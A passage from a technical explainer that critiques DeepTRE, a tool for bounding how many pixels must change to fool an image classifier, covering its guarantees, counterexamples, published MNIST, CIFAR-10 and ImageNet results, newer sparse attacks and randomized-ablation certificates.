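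Tightening then tries restoring each of these pixels separately. Restoring a, c or d leaves 0.38, 0.33 or 0.39 respectively, which is too little to keep the label flipped. Restoring b leaves 0.43, which is enough, so the attack shrinks to a, c and d, and the upper bound falls to 3. No other pixel can be restored, because the best pair among these three, a and c, removes only 0.37.

In the round t = 2, DeepTRE examines every pair:

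| Pair | Removed from the margin of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| a and c | 0.37 |
| b and c | 0.32 |
| a and d | 0.31 |
| a and b | 0.27 |
| b and d | 0.26 |
| c and d | 0.18 |

No pair flips the label, so the lower bound rises to 2. Since an attack with three pixels exists, the nearest adversarial distance is 3 and the safe radius is 2. The lower and upper bounds are now equal, so DeepTRE can skip round t = 3 for this image, which would take far more computation.

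Tightening does not always find the smallest attack. Suppose the image also has two pixels, e and f, that remove only 0.02 each but 0.45 together. In the first round they rank below d, and the greedy sequence flips the label before it reaches them. Tightening can only remove pixels from the attack, so it still ends with a, c and d, and the upper bound stays at 3. The round t = 2 measures e and f as a pair, ranks them first and finds that they flip the label. The safe radius of this image is 1. A later round can therefore improve the upper bound as well as the lower one, because it measures interactions that the earlier rankings missed.

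### The anytime estimate

The bounds are anytime bounds, meaning that a lower and an upper bound are available whenever the computation stops. If l is the lower bound and u the upper bound, Ruan and colleagues take the midpoint as the current estimate and half the gap as its error:

estimate = (l + u)/2, error = (u − l)/2.

For a test set, they apply the same formulas to the averages of the lower and upper bounds.

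These formulas ignore the offset of one between the safe radius, which l bounds, and the nearest adversarial distance, which u bounds. The four-pixel image shows the effect:

| Stage | l | u | Estimate from l and u | Possible safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, before tightening | 1 | 4 | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| t = 1, after tightening | 1 | 3 | 2 ± 1 | 1 or 2 |
| t = 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 2 |

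After the second round the safe radius is known exactly, but the formula still gives an error of 0.5. Replacing u with u − 1 corrects this, giving 2 ± 1, then 1.5 ± 0.5, and finally 2 ± 0.

The midpoint minimizes the worst-case error, but it is not the most likely value, and it can be far off for a single image with a wide gap. Ruan and colleagues show an image whose first attack changes 27 pixels. With a lower bound of 1, the midpoint is 14. They report that the error, which they call the "uncertainty radius", fell from 26 to 1 in the next round. By their own definition the first figure should be 13, since 26 is the whole gap between 1 and 27. If the 1 is also a whole gap, the safe radius of this image is 1 or 2, far below 14. In that case the lower bound was already almost right, and the midpoint was too high because the greedy attack changed many more pixels than necessary.

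### How many evaluations a round takes

In round t, DeepTRE evaluates each image once for every pixel set and grid setting. For an image with n pixels, the number of evaluations is

(number of sets of t pixels) × Δᵗ.

The 14-by-14 images in the following table are shrunken MNIST digits, on which Ruan and colleagues trained the smaller of their two main networks. The other network uses the original size of 28 by 28. The figures are for four grid values per pixel.

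| t | Pixel sets, 14×14 | Settings per set | Evaluations, 14×14 | Evaluations, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 4 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 16 | 305,760 | 4,910,976 |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | 64 | 79,089,920 | 5.1 billion |

(It is a coincidence that 784, the number of evaluations for a small image at t = 1, is also the number of pixels in a full-size one.)

For the small images, the second round takes 390 times as many evaluations as the first, and the third takes about 259 times as many as the second. Ruan and colleagues stopped at t = 3 for the small images and at t = 2 for the full-size ones. A third round at full size would take about 65 times as many evaluations per image as the third round at 14 by 14.

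Computing the upper bound adds relatively few evaluations. The sequence of accumulated changes has one image per pixel set, so a small image needs 196 more evaluations at t = 1 (a quarter of the number in the table) and 19,110 more at t = 2 (a sixteenth). Tightening the bound adds some more, depending on how many pixels the attack has changed.

A finer grid multiplies the number of evaluations by a factor that grows with t. Halving ε from 0.25 to 0.125 doubles the number of settings for a single pixel but multiplies the number for a set of three pixels by eight, which would bring the third round to about 633 million evaluations for a small image. Ruan and colleagues used a coarser grid when they compared DeepTRE with other attacks, setting ε to 0.5, which gives only two values per pixel. For some other experiments they set ε to 0.3, where the number of grid values depends on how their program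 rounds 1/0.3.

The total number of evaluations for a test set also depends on how many images need the later rounds. The first round takes about 4.2 million evaluations for all 5,300 small images. The third round alone would take about 420 billion if every image reached it. The method is practical only because it stops searching on an image once that image's safe radius is known, which often happens early for a fragile network.

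Memory limits can also force a program to split the "single query" into many batches. At t = 3, the table for one small image has 79 million columns of 196 values. At four bytes per value, it would fill about 62 gigabytes, and the computer in these experiments had 16. Each column differs from the original image in at most three values, so almost all of the table is repetition, and it makes sense to create each batch's columns just before the network processes them.

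Ruan and colleagues also suggest a faster version for real-time use, which replaces the exhaustive search with random sampling. Sampling can still find attacks and so provide upper bounds. But changing a set of pixels outside the sample might flip the label, so the search no longer guarantees the lower bound.

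## What DeepTRE's guarantees establish

Ruan and colleagues state three main theorems about the exhaustive version of DeepTRE. One is that grid search comes within a known error of a score's true minimum. Another is that if the lower bound is l, changing l or fewer pixels cannot alter the label. The third is that the upper bounds never rise and eventually reach the true value.

The grid theorem is sound, but applying it requires a number that the preprint does not give for any network. The lower-bound theorem is false for the procedure as published. All the upper bounds are valid, but they can rise from one round to the next.

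### What a grid search can miss

The grid theorem depends on how steeply the network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the smallest number K for which

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ K × (distance between x and y)

holds for all images x and y, where c is the confidence in the original label. If K is 2, moving one pixel by 0.1 changes the confidence by at most 0.2. The distance must be one that shrinks as two brightness values approach each other, such as L2, so L0 will not do.

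The proof is that some grid point is always close to the true minimum, and the score there can be higher by at most K times the distance between them. The main MNIST experiments use a step of 0.25, so a single pixel is never more than 0.125 from a grid value, and the true minimum can be up to 0.125K below the lowest score on the grid. At K = 8 this error is 1, the whole range of a confidence score, and the search then gives no information about the minimum.

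When t pixels change, the L2 distance to the nearest grid point can reach 0.125√t, so the error bound grows to 0.177K for pairs of pixels and 0.217K for sets of three. These bounds apply to DeepTRE because all other pixels keep their original values exactly. The theorem as printed gives a much weaker bound, 3.5K for a 784-pixel image, because it allows every pixel to be off the grid at once.

The error for one pixel could also exceed 0.125K, depending on which grid values DeepTRE uses. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the tool's developers, gives an example with a step of 0.1. For a black pixel, the search tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This grid leaves out 0, or black, but the original image already covers that value. If the search used the same kind of grid for a white pixel with a step of 0.25, the darkest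 value it tried would be 0.25, and the error for turning that pixel black could reach 0.25K.

DeepTRE does not subtract any of these errors before it raises the lower bound. Suppose a network has two labels, and its confidence in the original one is 0.9 at all four grid values of a pixel but dips to 0.4 at brightness 0.25, halfway between two of them. The dip has a slope of 4 on each side, so a K of 4 is enough. The label changes at the bottom of the dip, but every grid image keeps the original label, so DeepTRE raises the lower bound to 1 even though the safe radius is 0.

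Ruan and colleagues assume that K exists, which is reasonable for ordinary networks, but a proof needs a guaranteed upper bound on K, which sampling cannot provide. *CLEVER*, a program published by the developer huanzhang12, samples the sizes of a network's gradients and fits an extreme value distribution to them to estimate a lower bound on robustness. That estimate could be too high if the sample misses a steep region.

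### A counterexample with three labels

The lower bound could be wrong even if the grid contained every possible brightness, because DeepTRE checks the label only for the top-ranked pixel set. With three or more labels, changing a lower-ranked set can reduce confidence less and still change the label, if most of the lost confidence goes to a single other label.

Suppose a network gives an image the scores in the first row below, and two pixels, A and B, have the effects shown. All other pixels have almost no effect.

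| Image | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Fall in label 1 | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | | 1 |
| Pixel A changed | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Pixel B changed | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 2 |

Changing A lowers the confidence in label 1 more than changing B does, but labels 2 and 3 split the difference and neither overtakes label 1. When B is changed, label 2 gains all the confidence that label 1 loses and most of label 3's, so it overtakes label 1. DeepTRE ranks A first, finds that changing it leaves the label the same, and raises the lower bound to 1, although the safe radius is 0. The network has already evaluated the successful attack on B in the same batch, but DeepTRE doesn't check the resulting label.

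The same mistake can happen among the settings of a single pixel. For each pixel set, DeepTRE stores only the setting with the largest fall. If a pixel produces the scores in the second row at one brightness and those in the third row at another, the search keeps the harmless setting and discards the attack. Checking the stored image of every pixel set could therefore still miss an attack.

The proof in the preprint's appendix goes wrong at this point. It starts with an attack on at most l pixels, which lies inside some set of l pixels. The top-ranked set causes at least as large a fall as this one, and the error is to infer that the top-ranked image must also have a new label. In the example, A's fall of 0.24 is larger than B's 0.16, but A's label stays the same. The proof also relies on the assumption that an attack somewhere in a box shows up in the one image stored for that box, which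 can fail because of the gaps in the grid and the discarded settings.

Wu repeats the inference in words, arguing that if the most sensitive set cannot change the classification, no other set can. The later conference paper keeps the same check and refers readers to the preprint for the convergence analysis. The README in Ruan and colleagues' code repository contains no correction either. The counterexample applies to the procedure these texts describe, but the program may check more labels than they describe.

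### When the label check is reliable

With two labels, checking only the top-ranked image is enough on the grid if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1. Wu also allows logits, the raw scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities, which have no fixed sum. Suppose the logits are 3 and 1 for the original image, 2 and 0 after one change, and 2.5 and 2.8 after another. The first change lowers the original label's score more but keeps the label, while the second flips it, so the check misses the flip even with two labels.

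With more than two labels, the check is reliable on the grid if the lowest probability for the original label is above one half, because no other label can have a higher probability anywhere on the grid. The check can fail only when the top-ranked image keeps its label with a probability of one half or less, which for ten digits means between 0.1 and 0.5. Such cases may be uncommon for networks that are confident about most digits, but Ruan and colleagues do not report how often they occur.

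Tightening can expose a false lower bound. If changing A and B together gives label 2, DeepTRE finds a two-pixel attack, and tightening then restores A and finds that changing B alone is enough. The upper bound on the nearest adversarial distance becomes 1, while the lower bound on the safe radius is also 1. These bounds contradict each other, because the first means that some one-pixel change succeeds and the second means that none does. The formula for the anytime estimate still gives an error of zero, half the difference between the bounds, which makes the contradiction look like a perfect result.

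### Repairing the lower bound

To fix the label check, DeepTRE can look at the predicted label of every grid image in the round and raise the lower bound only if no label has changed. The network already computes the scores for all labels, so this adds only a comparison for each image and no further evaluations.

Ranking images by their margin, which is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label, does the same thing. In the example, the margin is 0.02 for A and −0.07 for B, so B comes first. If any grid image has a new label, the one with the smallest margin does, so checking that image is enough.

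This makes the lower bound correct for grid values. Extending it to every brightness between them requires the Lipschitz constant. If each label's score changes by at most K times the L2 distance, the margin changes by at most twice that. With grid step ε and no pixel more than ε/2 from a grid value, the label is safe throughout all boxes of t pixels if

smallest margin on the grid > K × ε × √t.

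At ε = 0.25 and t = 1, the condition requires the smallest margin to exceed 0.25K. No margin can be larger than 1, so the condition always fails when K is 4 or more. Pixel A's margin of 0.02 would require K to be below 0.08. But changing A moves a score by 0.24, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so K is at least 0.24 and an image with such a small margin cannot meet the condition on this grid.

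A finer grid reduces the error in each score, but the number of evaluations it needs rises quickly with t. With K = 8, keeping the error to 0.05 takes 80 values for a single pixel. For sets of three pixels, it takes 139 values per pixel, or about 2.7 million settings per set instead of 64. The third round on one 14-by-14 image would then need about 3.3 trillion evaluations, compared with 79 million on the original grid.

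K is unnecessary for digital images if every possible pixel value is tested. An MNIST file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Wu describes trying all 256 values as the ideal that the coarser grid replaces. For t = 1 this is feasible, at 784 × 256 = 200,704 evaluations per full-size image. Together with the repaired label check, it would prove that no one-pixel change to the stored file alters the label. Testing all pairs of pixels would take about 20 billion evaluations per image. The exact verifiers Calzone and CoVerD avoid this growth by analyzing whole ranges of brightness instead of trying individual values.

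### Why the upper bounds are valid

Each upper bound comes with an altered image that the network labels differently from the original. Anyone with the network can check the bound by running the altered image once and counting the pixels that differ. The bound does not depend on K, the grid or the ranking.

The bound from a successful attack would hold even if DeepTRE combined the pixel changes incorrectly, as long as the network has labelled the final image and the pixel values are between 0 and 1. Such a mistake could make the attack larger than necessary or prevent DeepTRE from finding one.

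The procedure might not find an attack. Ruan and colleagues assume that the label flips at some point as the changes accumulate, but changes that are damaging on their own can cancel each other out when combined. If the label never flips, the only upper bound on the safe radius is the total number of pixels.

### Upper bounds that rise

The upper-bound theorem also includes the guarantee that a later round never gives a worse bound than an earlier one. The proof relies on the claim that a pixel set with a larger fall in confidence leads to an attack that changes no more pixels than the attack from a set with a smaller fall. This claim is false, because the size of the fall does not determine how many pixels an attack needs to change.

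Suppose a network has two labels, and the label flips when pixel changes reduce the margin by more than 0.40. Changing pixel a, b or c alone reduces it by 0.16, 0.15 or 0.14, respectively. Changing d, e, f or g alone reduces it by only 0.01, but changing d and e together reduces it by 0.33, and changing f and g together reduces it by 0.32. Otherwise, the effects add up.

In round t = 1, DeepTRE applies a, b and c, which together remove 0.45 and flip the label. No two of them flip it, so the upper bound is 3. In round t = 2, the pair d and e ranks first and the pair f and g second. The first pair alone does not flip the label, but the two pairs together remove 0.65 and do. Tightening cannot shorten this attack, because restoring any one of the four pixels leaves at most 0.34 removed, so the upper bound rises from 3 to 4.

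Keeping the smallest upper bound found so far solves the problem. In this example, the bound stays at 3, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bounds then never rise, regardless of the ranking, and each remains valid because its attack is still available.

### Convergence on the grid

With the repaired label check, convergence is easy to prove. DeepTRE tries every grid setting of every set of t pixels before moving on to t + 1. If a grid attack exists, the search therefore finds one that changes the fewest possible pixels, T. The lower bound on the safe radius is then T − 1, and the upper bound on the nearest adversarial distance is T. There are only n pixels, so the search must end.

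The preprint's proof that the error shrinks to zero does not cover the ordinary case in which an attack exists. In the proof, the lower bound rises to n, the total number of pixels, where it meets the upper bound. But if an attack exists, a correct lower bound stops below the number of pixels the attack changes, and the two printed bounds still differ by one.

The search also converges to the answer for the grid, which can differ from the answer for all possible images. In the example with a dip at brightness 0.25, DeepTRE uses the same four values in every later round, so it never tries 0.25. It could finish with both bounds at five pixels even though changing one pixel is enough. To converge to the true radius, it would have to refine the grid as well. Because the scores are continuous, an attack that gives another class a strictly higher score still works after a slight shift in brightness,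 so a fine enough grid contains a successful attack on the same pixels.

Even on the original grid, full convergence is practical only when an attack can succeed by changing a few pixels. For a full-size MNIST image, round t = 5 alone takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ evaluations, or roughly 80 years at a million per second. Memory can run out long before that. Gao and Zhang (2022) applied DeepTRE to a network that recognises the surroundings of high-speed trains, but their verification stopped early because the computer ran out of memory.

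### Which results count as proofs

Without further assumptions, DeepTRE can prove the exact safe radius only when it is 0, which it does by finding a one-pixel attack, since no attack can change fewer pixels. An attack found at t = 2 or later does fool the network, but it can be called a nearest or "ground-truth" adversarial example only if the lower bounds from earlier rounds are correct.

| Output | Status |
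|---|---|
| Upper bound with its altered image | Proof |
| Safe radius of 0, shown by a one-pixel attack | Proof |
| Lower bound from the published label check | Estimate, unless extra conditions hold |
| Lower bound if all grid images keep their label | Proof for grid values only |
| Lower bound if the smallest margin also exceeds K × ε × √t, for a proven K | Proof for all brightness values |
| "Ground-truth" adversarial example at t = 2 or above | Proven attack; as reliable as the earlier lower bounds in its claim to be nearest |
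| Midpoint between the bounds | Estimate |

For a test set, the average of the upper bounds is a proven upper bound on the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. The average of the published lower bounds is an estimate, but a few mistakes would change it only slightly. If the check wrongly raises the bound from 0 to 1 for 2 images in 100, the average is too high by 0.02. The error could be much larger if the grid regularly misses attacks, and measuring how often that happens would require a finer search or an exact verifier.

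## DeepTRE's results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

DeepTRE's published measurements date from 2018 and 2019. The attacks prove the upper bounds, but the lower bounds are estimates because the label check has gaps. The networks were small even for their time, and better attacks for finding the upper bounds now exist.

### Shrunken digits

Ruan and colleagues trained a network, sDNN, on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. sDNN has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer that produces the ten scores. They ran DeepTRE on 5,300 test images, with t up to 3, on a laptop with a graphics card. The estimated average safe radius was 1.97 pixels after the first round, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image, and 2.1 pixels at the end.

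Ruan and colleagues describe the difference between 1.97 and 2.1 as a relative error of under 7 percent, and conclude that the first round gives a good approximation at very low cost. But nobody could have known that error after the first round. Under the published procedure, a lower bound cannot rise above 1 at t = 1, so the average lower bound was at most 1. The estimate is the midpoint of the two averages, so the average upper bound must have been at least

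2 × 1.97 − 1 = 2.94.

The printed error formula therefore gives at least 0.97, about half the estimate. The midpoint was close to the final value because the lower bounds later rose by nearly as much as the upper bounds fell. On another network, the first attacks might be much too large and pull the midpoint far above the true average.

The final 2.1 is also hard to interpret because of the offset of one. If nearly all images had converged and the program used the printed formulas, each midpoint was half a pixel above the safe radius, so the average safe radius was about 1.6. If the program instead recorded the nearest adversarial distance for finished images, the average safe radius was about 1.1. This half-pixel difference is large for a network this fragile.

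The image whose first attack changed 27 of the 196 pixels was one of the worst cases in the set. Its reported uncertainty radius of 26 is the whole gap between its bounds, not half of it. If the radius of 1 reported for the second round is also the whole gap, DeepTRE found an attack in that round that changed two or three pixels, so the first attack changed at least nine times as many pixels as necessary.

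### Full-size digits

The second network, DNN-0, classifies the original 28-by-28 digits. It has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with tens of thousands of hidden neurons. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepTRE on 2,400 images up to t = 2 and report tight estimates for most of them, but show the averages only in a plot.

Stopping at t = 2 limits the lower bound to 2. An image that withstands every two-pixel change on the grid keeps a gap unless DeepTRE has found a three-pixel attack on it. (The verifier of Deng and colleagues now proves robustness to as many as five changed pixels on some MNIST images.)

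The two networks' averages are not directly comparable, because each pixel of a shrunken digit covers the area of four original pixels. Changing 2.1 pixels of a shrunken image alters about 1 percent of it, the same share as changing 8.4 pixels at full size.

### The comparison with earlier attacks

DeepTRE's upper bounds come from attacks, so Ruan and colleagues also tested it as an attack tool. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and compared DeepTRE with five other methods on 1,000 test images. They used only the first round, t = 1.

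On CIFAR-10, DeepTRE changed 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of all the methods. On MNIST, it changed fewer pixels than JSMA, DLV and SafeCV, but about as many as DeepGame and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack, which starts from a small L2 change and prunes it). The preprint's claim that DeepTRE "dominates all existing approaches" is therefore too strong for MNIST.

If the 2.62 covers all 1,000 images, their average nearest adversarial distance is at most 2.62 pixels and their average safe radius at most 1.62. These bounds hold whether the program counted pixels or colour values, because each colour value belongs to only one pixel. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 99.83 percent in training but only 78.30 percent in testing. At the test rate, it would misclassify about 217 of the 1,000 images before any attack. Ruan and colleagues do not mention removing these images. If the misclassified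 images had the same average distance as the rest, scoring them as zero would lower the average from 2.62 to about 2.05.

The speed differences on MNIST were large:

| Method | DeepTRE's speed advantage |
|---|---|
| JSMA | 18 times |
| C&W | 100 times |
| SafeCV | 357 times |
| DLV | 1,050 times |

Ruan and colleagues ran JSMA with each wrong label as a target, while DeepTRE could stop at any wrong label, which might explain part of the 18-fold difference. They also limited C&W to 100 iterations. A longer run might have found smaller attacks, but it would have taken even more time.

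DeepTRE ran 38 times faster on the MNIST network and 93 times faster on the CIFAR-10 network with parallel processing on a GPU than without it on an ordinary processor. These figures combine the effects of batching and switching to a GPU, so they do not show how much batching alone contributes.

### Newer sparse attacks

The methods in this comparison are no longer good baselines. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, got around the flat slope of the pixel count by replacing it with a smooth function. A change of size z counts as

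z² / (z² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, almost a full pixel, and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The attack can follow the combined slope of this function and the network's scores. After each step, it resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network, so that fewer pixels change, and lowers it otherwise.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on two MNIST networks that other researchers had trained to resist L2 and L-infinity attacks. The table gives the median number of changed pixels for several attacks. BB follows the boundary between two labels, and one version starts from an image that already has a different label.

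| Attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 | 463 |
| VFGA | 27 | 57 |
| BB, starting from another label | 19 | 89 |
| FMN | 29 | 24 |
| BB | 18 | 18 |
| σ-zero | 16 | 9 |

The choice of attack changes which network looks more robust. VFGA needs about twice as many pixels on the second network as on the first, while σ-zero needs about half as many on the second as on the first. Using VFGA alone would have led to the wrong choice of network by this measure, because its attacks on the second network changed more than six times as many pixels as necessary. These figures are medians and come from different networks than DeepTRE's averages, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues count colour values rather than pixels.

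In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced GRS, a stronger attack for a fixed number of pixels. GRS starts with k random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and whether to set each new colour value to the minimum or maximum of its range. It keeps a swap only if the network's output shows that it helped, because gradients are a poor guide to such large changes.

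On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 6.0 percent of the test images kept their correct label against GRS at five pixels, and 0.1 percent did at ten. Against σ-zero, the figures were 26.7 and 3.2 percent. (σ-zero was designed to find the smallest attack, not to succeed within a fixed limit, which may put it at a disadvantage here.)

The results for another attack, GreedyPixel, are more relevant to DeepTRE because GreedyPixel, like DeepTRE's greedy step, changes pixels in a fixed order. It ranks them once, on the original image. It left 61.1 percent of the images correctly classified when it could change up to five pixels. DeepTRE's direct measurements and later tightening may make it better than GreedyPixel, but it cannot replace a poorly chosen pixel with one it has not yet tried, as GRS can. Neither of the newer papers tests DeepTRE.

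DeepTRE's lower bound does not depend on how it finds attacks, so a user can replace the greedy step with a newer method and keep the rest. One could bound the average safe radius with GRS by running it at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then adding up the fractions of images that survive, following the tail-sum identity. Combining attacks makes sense because even the best one misses some images. At five pixels, using GRS together with three older attacks reduced the surviving share from 6.0 to 5.0 percent.

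### Seven network designs

Ruan and colleagues also used DeepTRE to look for design choices that make a network more robust. They trained seven MNIST networks with the same training settings, then ran DeepTRE to t = 2 on 1,000 test images for each network. Some of the designs use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

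| Network | Convolutional layers | Batch normalisation layers | Fully connected layers | Dropout layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 97.75% |
| DNN-2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 97.95% |
| DNN-3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98.38% |
| DNN-4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.06% |
| DNN-5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 99.16% |
| DNN-6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 99.13% |
| DNN-7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 99.41% |

They conclude that very deep networks are less robust, as DNN-7 shows, and that too many convolutional layers reduce robustness, since DNN-6 did much worse than DNN-5. They also conclude that batch normalisation may help, since DNN-3 did better than DNN-2.

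Of the pairs compared, only DNN-2 and DNN-3 differ in a single way. DNN-6 has one more convolutional layer than DNN-5, but its batch normalisation also comes after the third convolutional layer instead of the second, and its first fully connected layer receives more inputs. DNN-7 differs from DNN-6 in depth, filter numbers, batch normalisation, dropout and the size of a fully connected layer, any of which could have lowered its robustness.

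Even the comparison of DNN-2 with DNN-3 is based on one training run per design. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design produce different networks, possibly with different average safe radii. If batch normalisation had no effect, DNN-3 would still have the larger radius about half the time. With five runs of each design, the chance that all five networks with batch normalisation would have larger radii than all five without it by luck is 1 in 252. Testing more images does not solve this, because it only measures the same two networks more precisely.

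One run is enough to choose between two already trained networks, a narrower purpose that Ruan and colleagues also suggest. That choice only requires knowing which network is more robust, not why.

The paper's claim that higher accuracy does not guarantee higher robustness is also better supported than its claims about design, provided the robustness ranking is right. DNN-1 and DNN-3 were more robust than DNN-6 and DNN-7 despite lower test accuracy, and one such pair is enough to show this. But seven networks with accuracies within 1.7 percentage points of each other are weak evidence of how accuracy and robustness are related in general.

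### When the bounds leave a ranking undecided

The ranking itself depends on the bounds. If L and U are the average lower and upper bounds that DeepTRE reports, network A certainly has a larger average safe radius than network B when

L for A > (U for B) − 1.

For example, suppose A has bounds of 1.6 and 5.0, and B has bounds of 1.8 and 4.0. B may be the more robust network even though A's midpoint is higher, at 3.3 against 2.9, because A's average safe radius could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.0 and B's anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0. Comparing the bounds image by image does not help, because the average of the differences has the same limits as the difference between the averages.

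At t = 2, L cannot exceed 2, so the condition can hold only if the average attack on B changes fewer than three pixels. If the attacks on each of the seven networks had averaged three pixels or more, DeepTRE could not have proved any ranking among them, however far apart their midpoints were. Ruan and colleagues publish the bounds for the seven networks only as plots and discuss the ranking without checking whether the condition holds.

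A midpoint can also be high because the attack worked badly on that network, as VFGA did on the second MNIST network above. Running a stronger attack on all seven networks would check for this with little extra compute, since it needs no further rounds of the exhaustive search. It could narrow some of the intervals enough that they no longer overlap, or show that part of the apparent advantage came from the greedy attack's poor performance.

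### Generating test inputs

Ruan and colleagues also measured the percentage of hidden neurons that DeepTRE can activate when it generates test inputs. DeepTRE activated 98.95 percent on MNIST and 98.63 percent on CIFAR-10, while the testing tool DeepConcolic activated 97.60 and 84.98 percent.

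## Pixel-count robustness on ImageNet networks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained on it usually receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, 64 times as many as in an MNIST digit. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepTRE on five well-known ImageNet networks, but only for the first round, which varies one pixel at a time. A method called random ablation gives guarantees for many more pixels on images of this size. These guarantees apply to a specially built classifier that takes a vote over thousands of copies of the image, each with most of its pixels missing.

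### DeepTRE's bounds for one photograph

The five networks were AlexNet, which has 8 layers, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose names give their layer counts. Ruan and colleagues used pretrained versions and tested them on 20 randomly chosen photographs, using a notebook computer. They plotted the bounds for only one photograph, so the result is an estimate of each network's robustness around that photograph, not an average safe radius.

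Their text gives numbers for two of the networks. On AlexNet, the bounds met at 2, which means that DeepTRE found a two-pixel attack and no one-pixel attack. On VGG-16, the "local robustness" was 15, the highest of the five. The 15 could be the midpoint between the bounds or the size of the smallest attack found. A lower bound at t = 1 cannot exceed one pixel, so if 15 is the midpoint, the upper bound was at least

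2 × 15 − 1 = 29.

AlexNet's result does not show which reading is right. For a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 2, the printed formula gives a midpoint of 1.5, not 2, so the program may have treated finished images differently.

Under either reading, the bounds do not show that VGG-16 is more robust than AlexNet on this photograph. AlexNet's safe radius is 1 if the lower bound is correct. VGG-16's is from 1 to 14 if the attack changed 15 pixels, or from 1 to 28 if it changed 29. The greedy search might have missed a two-pixel attack on VGG-16, in which case the two networks would have the same safe radius. After one round, DeepTRE can only distinguish networks that a one-pixel attack can fool from networks that seem to withstand all such attacks.

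The lower bound of 1 is also less reliable here than on MNIST. DeepTRE's label check is reliable when the predicted label has a probability above 0.5, but an ImageNet network divides probability among 1,000 labels and can predict a label with a probability of 0.3.

Ruan and colleagues also plotted the sensitivity of each pixel in a saliency map, where brighter areas mark pixels that do more damage when changed. AlexNet's map had a large bright area and VGG-16's had none. These maps show only the effect of changing each pixel alone, so two dark pixels could still flip the label if changed together.

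### Whether deeper networks are less robust

In both papers, Ruan and colleagues conclude from this photograph that among networks of similar structure, the deeper one is less robust. VGG-19 did worse than VGG-16, and ResNet-101 did worse than ResNet-50. The pattern does not hold across different structures, since AlexNet has the fewest layers of the five networks and did worst.

Two pairs of networks and one photograph are very little evidence for a general claim about depth. If depth had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the shallower network would do better in both a quarter of the time. A different photograph could also reverse either result. The other 19 photographs would have helped, but the papers show only examples of attacks and saliency maps for them, not averages or a count of how often the shallower network did better.

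All the lower bounds are 0 or 1, so any difference of more than 1 between two networks comes from the upper bounds. As with the seven MNIST networks, one network may therefore appear more robust than another because the attack on it was poor.

### The cost of a second round

A second round would test every pair of pixels. A 224-by-224 image has

50,176 × 50,175 / 2 = 1,258,790,400

pairs. With four brightness values per pixel, each pair has 16 settings, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁰ evaluations. At 1,000 evaluations per second, this takes 233 days for one photograph and one network. Testing all 20 photographs on all five networks would take about 64 years.

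Even this is an underestimate for colour images, because it gives each pixel only four settings. A pixel has three colour values, so trying four levels for each gives 64 settings per pixel and 4,096 per pair of pixels. The search could instead count each of the image's 150,528 colour values as a separate unit. The table compares these options at 1,000 evaluations per second.

| What the search varies | First round | Second round |
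|---|---|---|
| Whole pixels, four settings each | 3 minutes | 233 days |
| Single colour values, four levels each | 10 minutes | 5.7 years |
| Whole pixels, all 64 colour settings | 54 minutes | 163 years |

The grid step of 0.3 in these experiments may have given only three levels, which would shorten the 233 days to 131.

A second round could raise the lower bound only from 1 to 2. It might also find a smaller attack, but sparse attacks that do not test every pair can do that with far less computation. Proving that a photograph withstands changes to 10 or 20 pixels requires a method that does not check the pixel sets one by one.

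### Voting over copies with missing pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid this search by changing the classifier. They make many copies of an image, keep k randomly chosen pixels in each, and mark the rest as missing. A network called the base classifier labels each copy, and the label with the most votes is the prediction. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which means classifying an image by a vote over randomly altered copies. Most other forms add noise to every pixel.

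An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the copies that include at least one of those pixels. If few copies do, and the original vote had a large enough margin, the attacker cannot change the winner. This argument does not depend on the base classifier's internals, so it applies to networks of any size.

The earlier image of four grey pixels with brightness 0.9 has four possible copies if each copy keeps one pixel. A base classifier that labels bright pixels "light" gives that label to all four. Changing one pixel can change at most one vote, which leaves "light" ahead by three to one, but changing two pixels can produce a tie. Counting the affected copies therefore proves that the voting classifier has a safe radius of 1.

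The base classifier has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi do this by replacing each colour value s with the pair (s, 1 − s). Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a missing value is (0, 0), which no real colour can produce. The network therefore needs six input channels for a colour image instead of three. They also train the base classifier on images with missing pixels, since an ordinary network has not learned to recognise a photograph from 2 percent of its pixels.

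### How many votes a certificate needs

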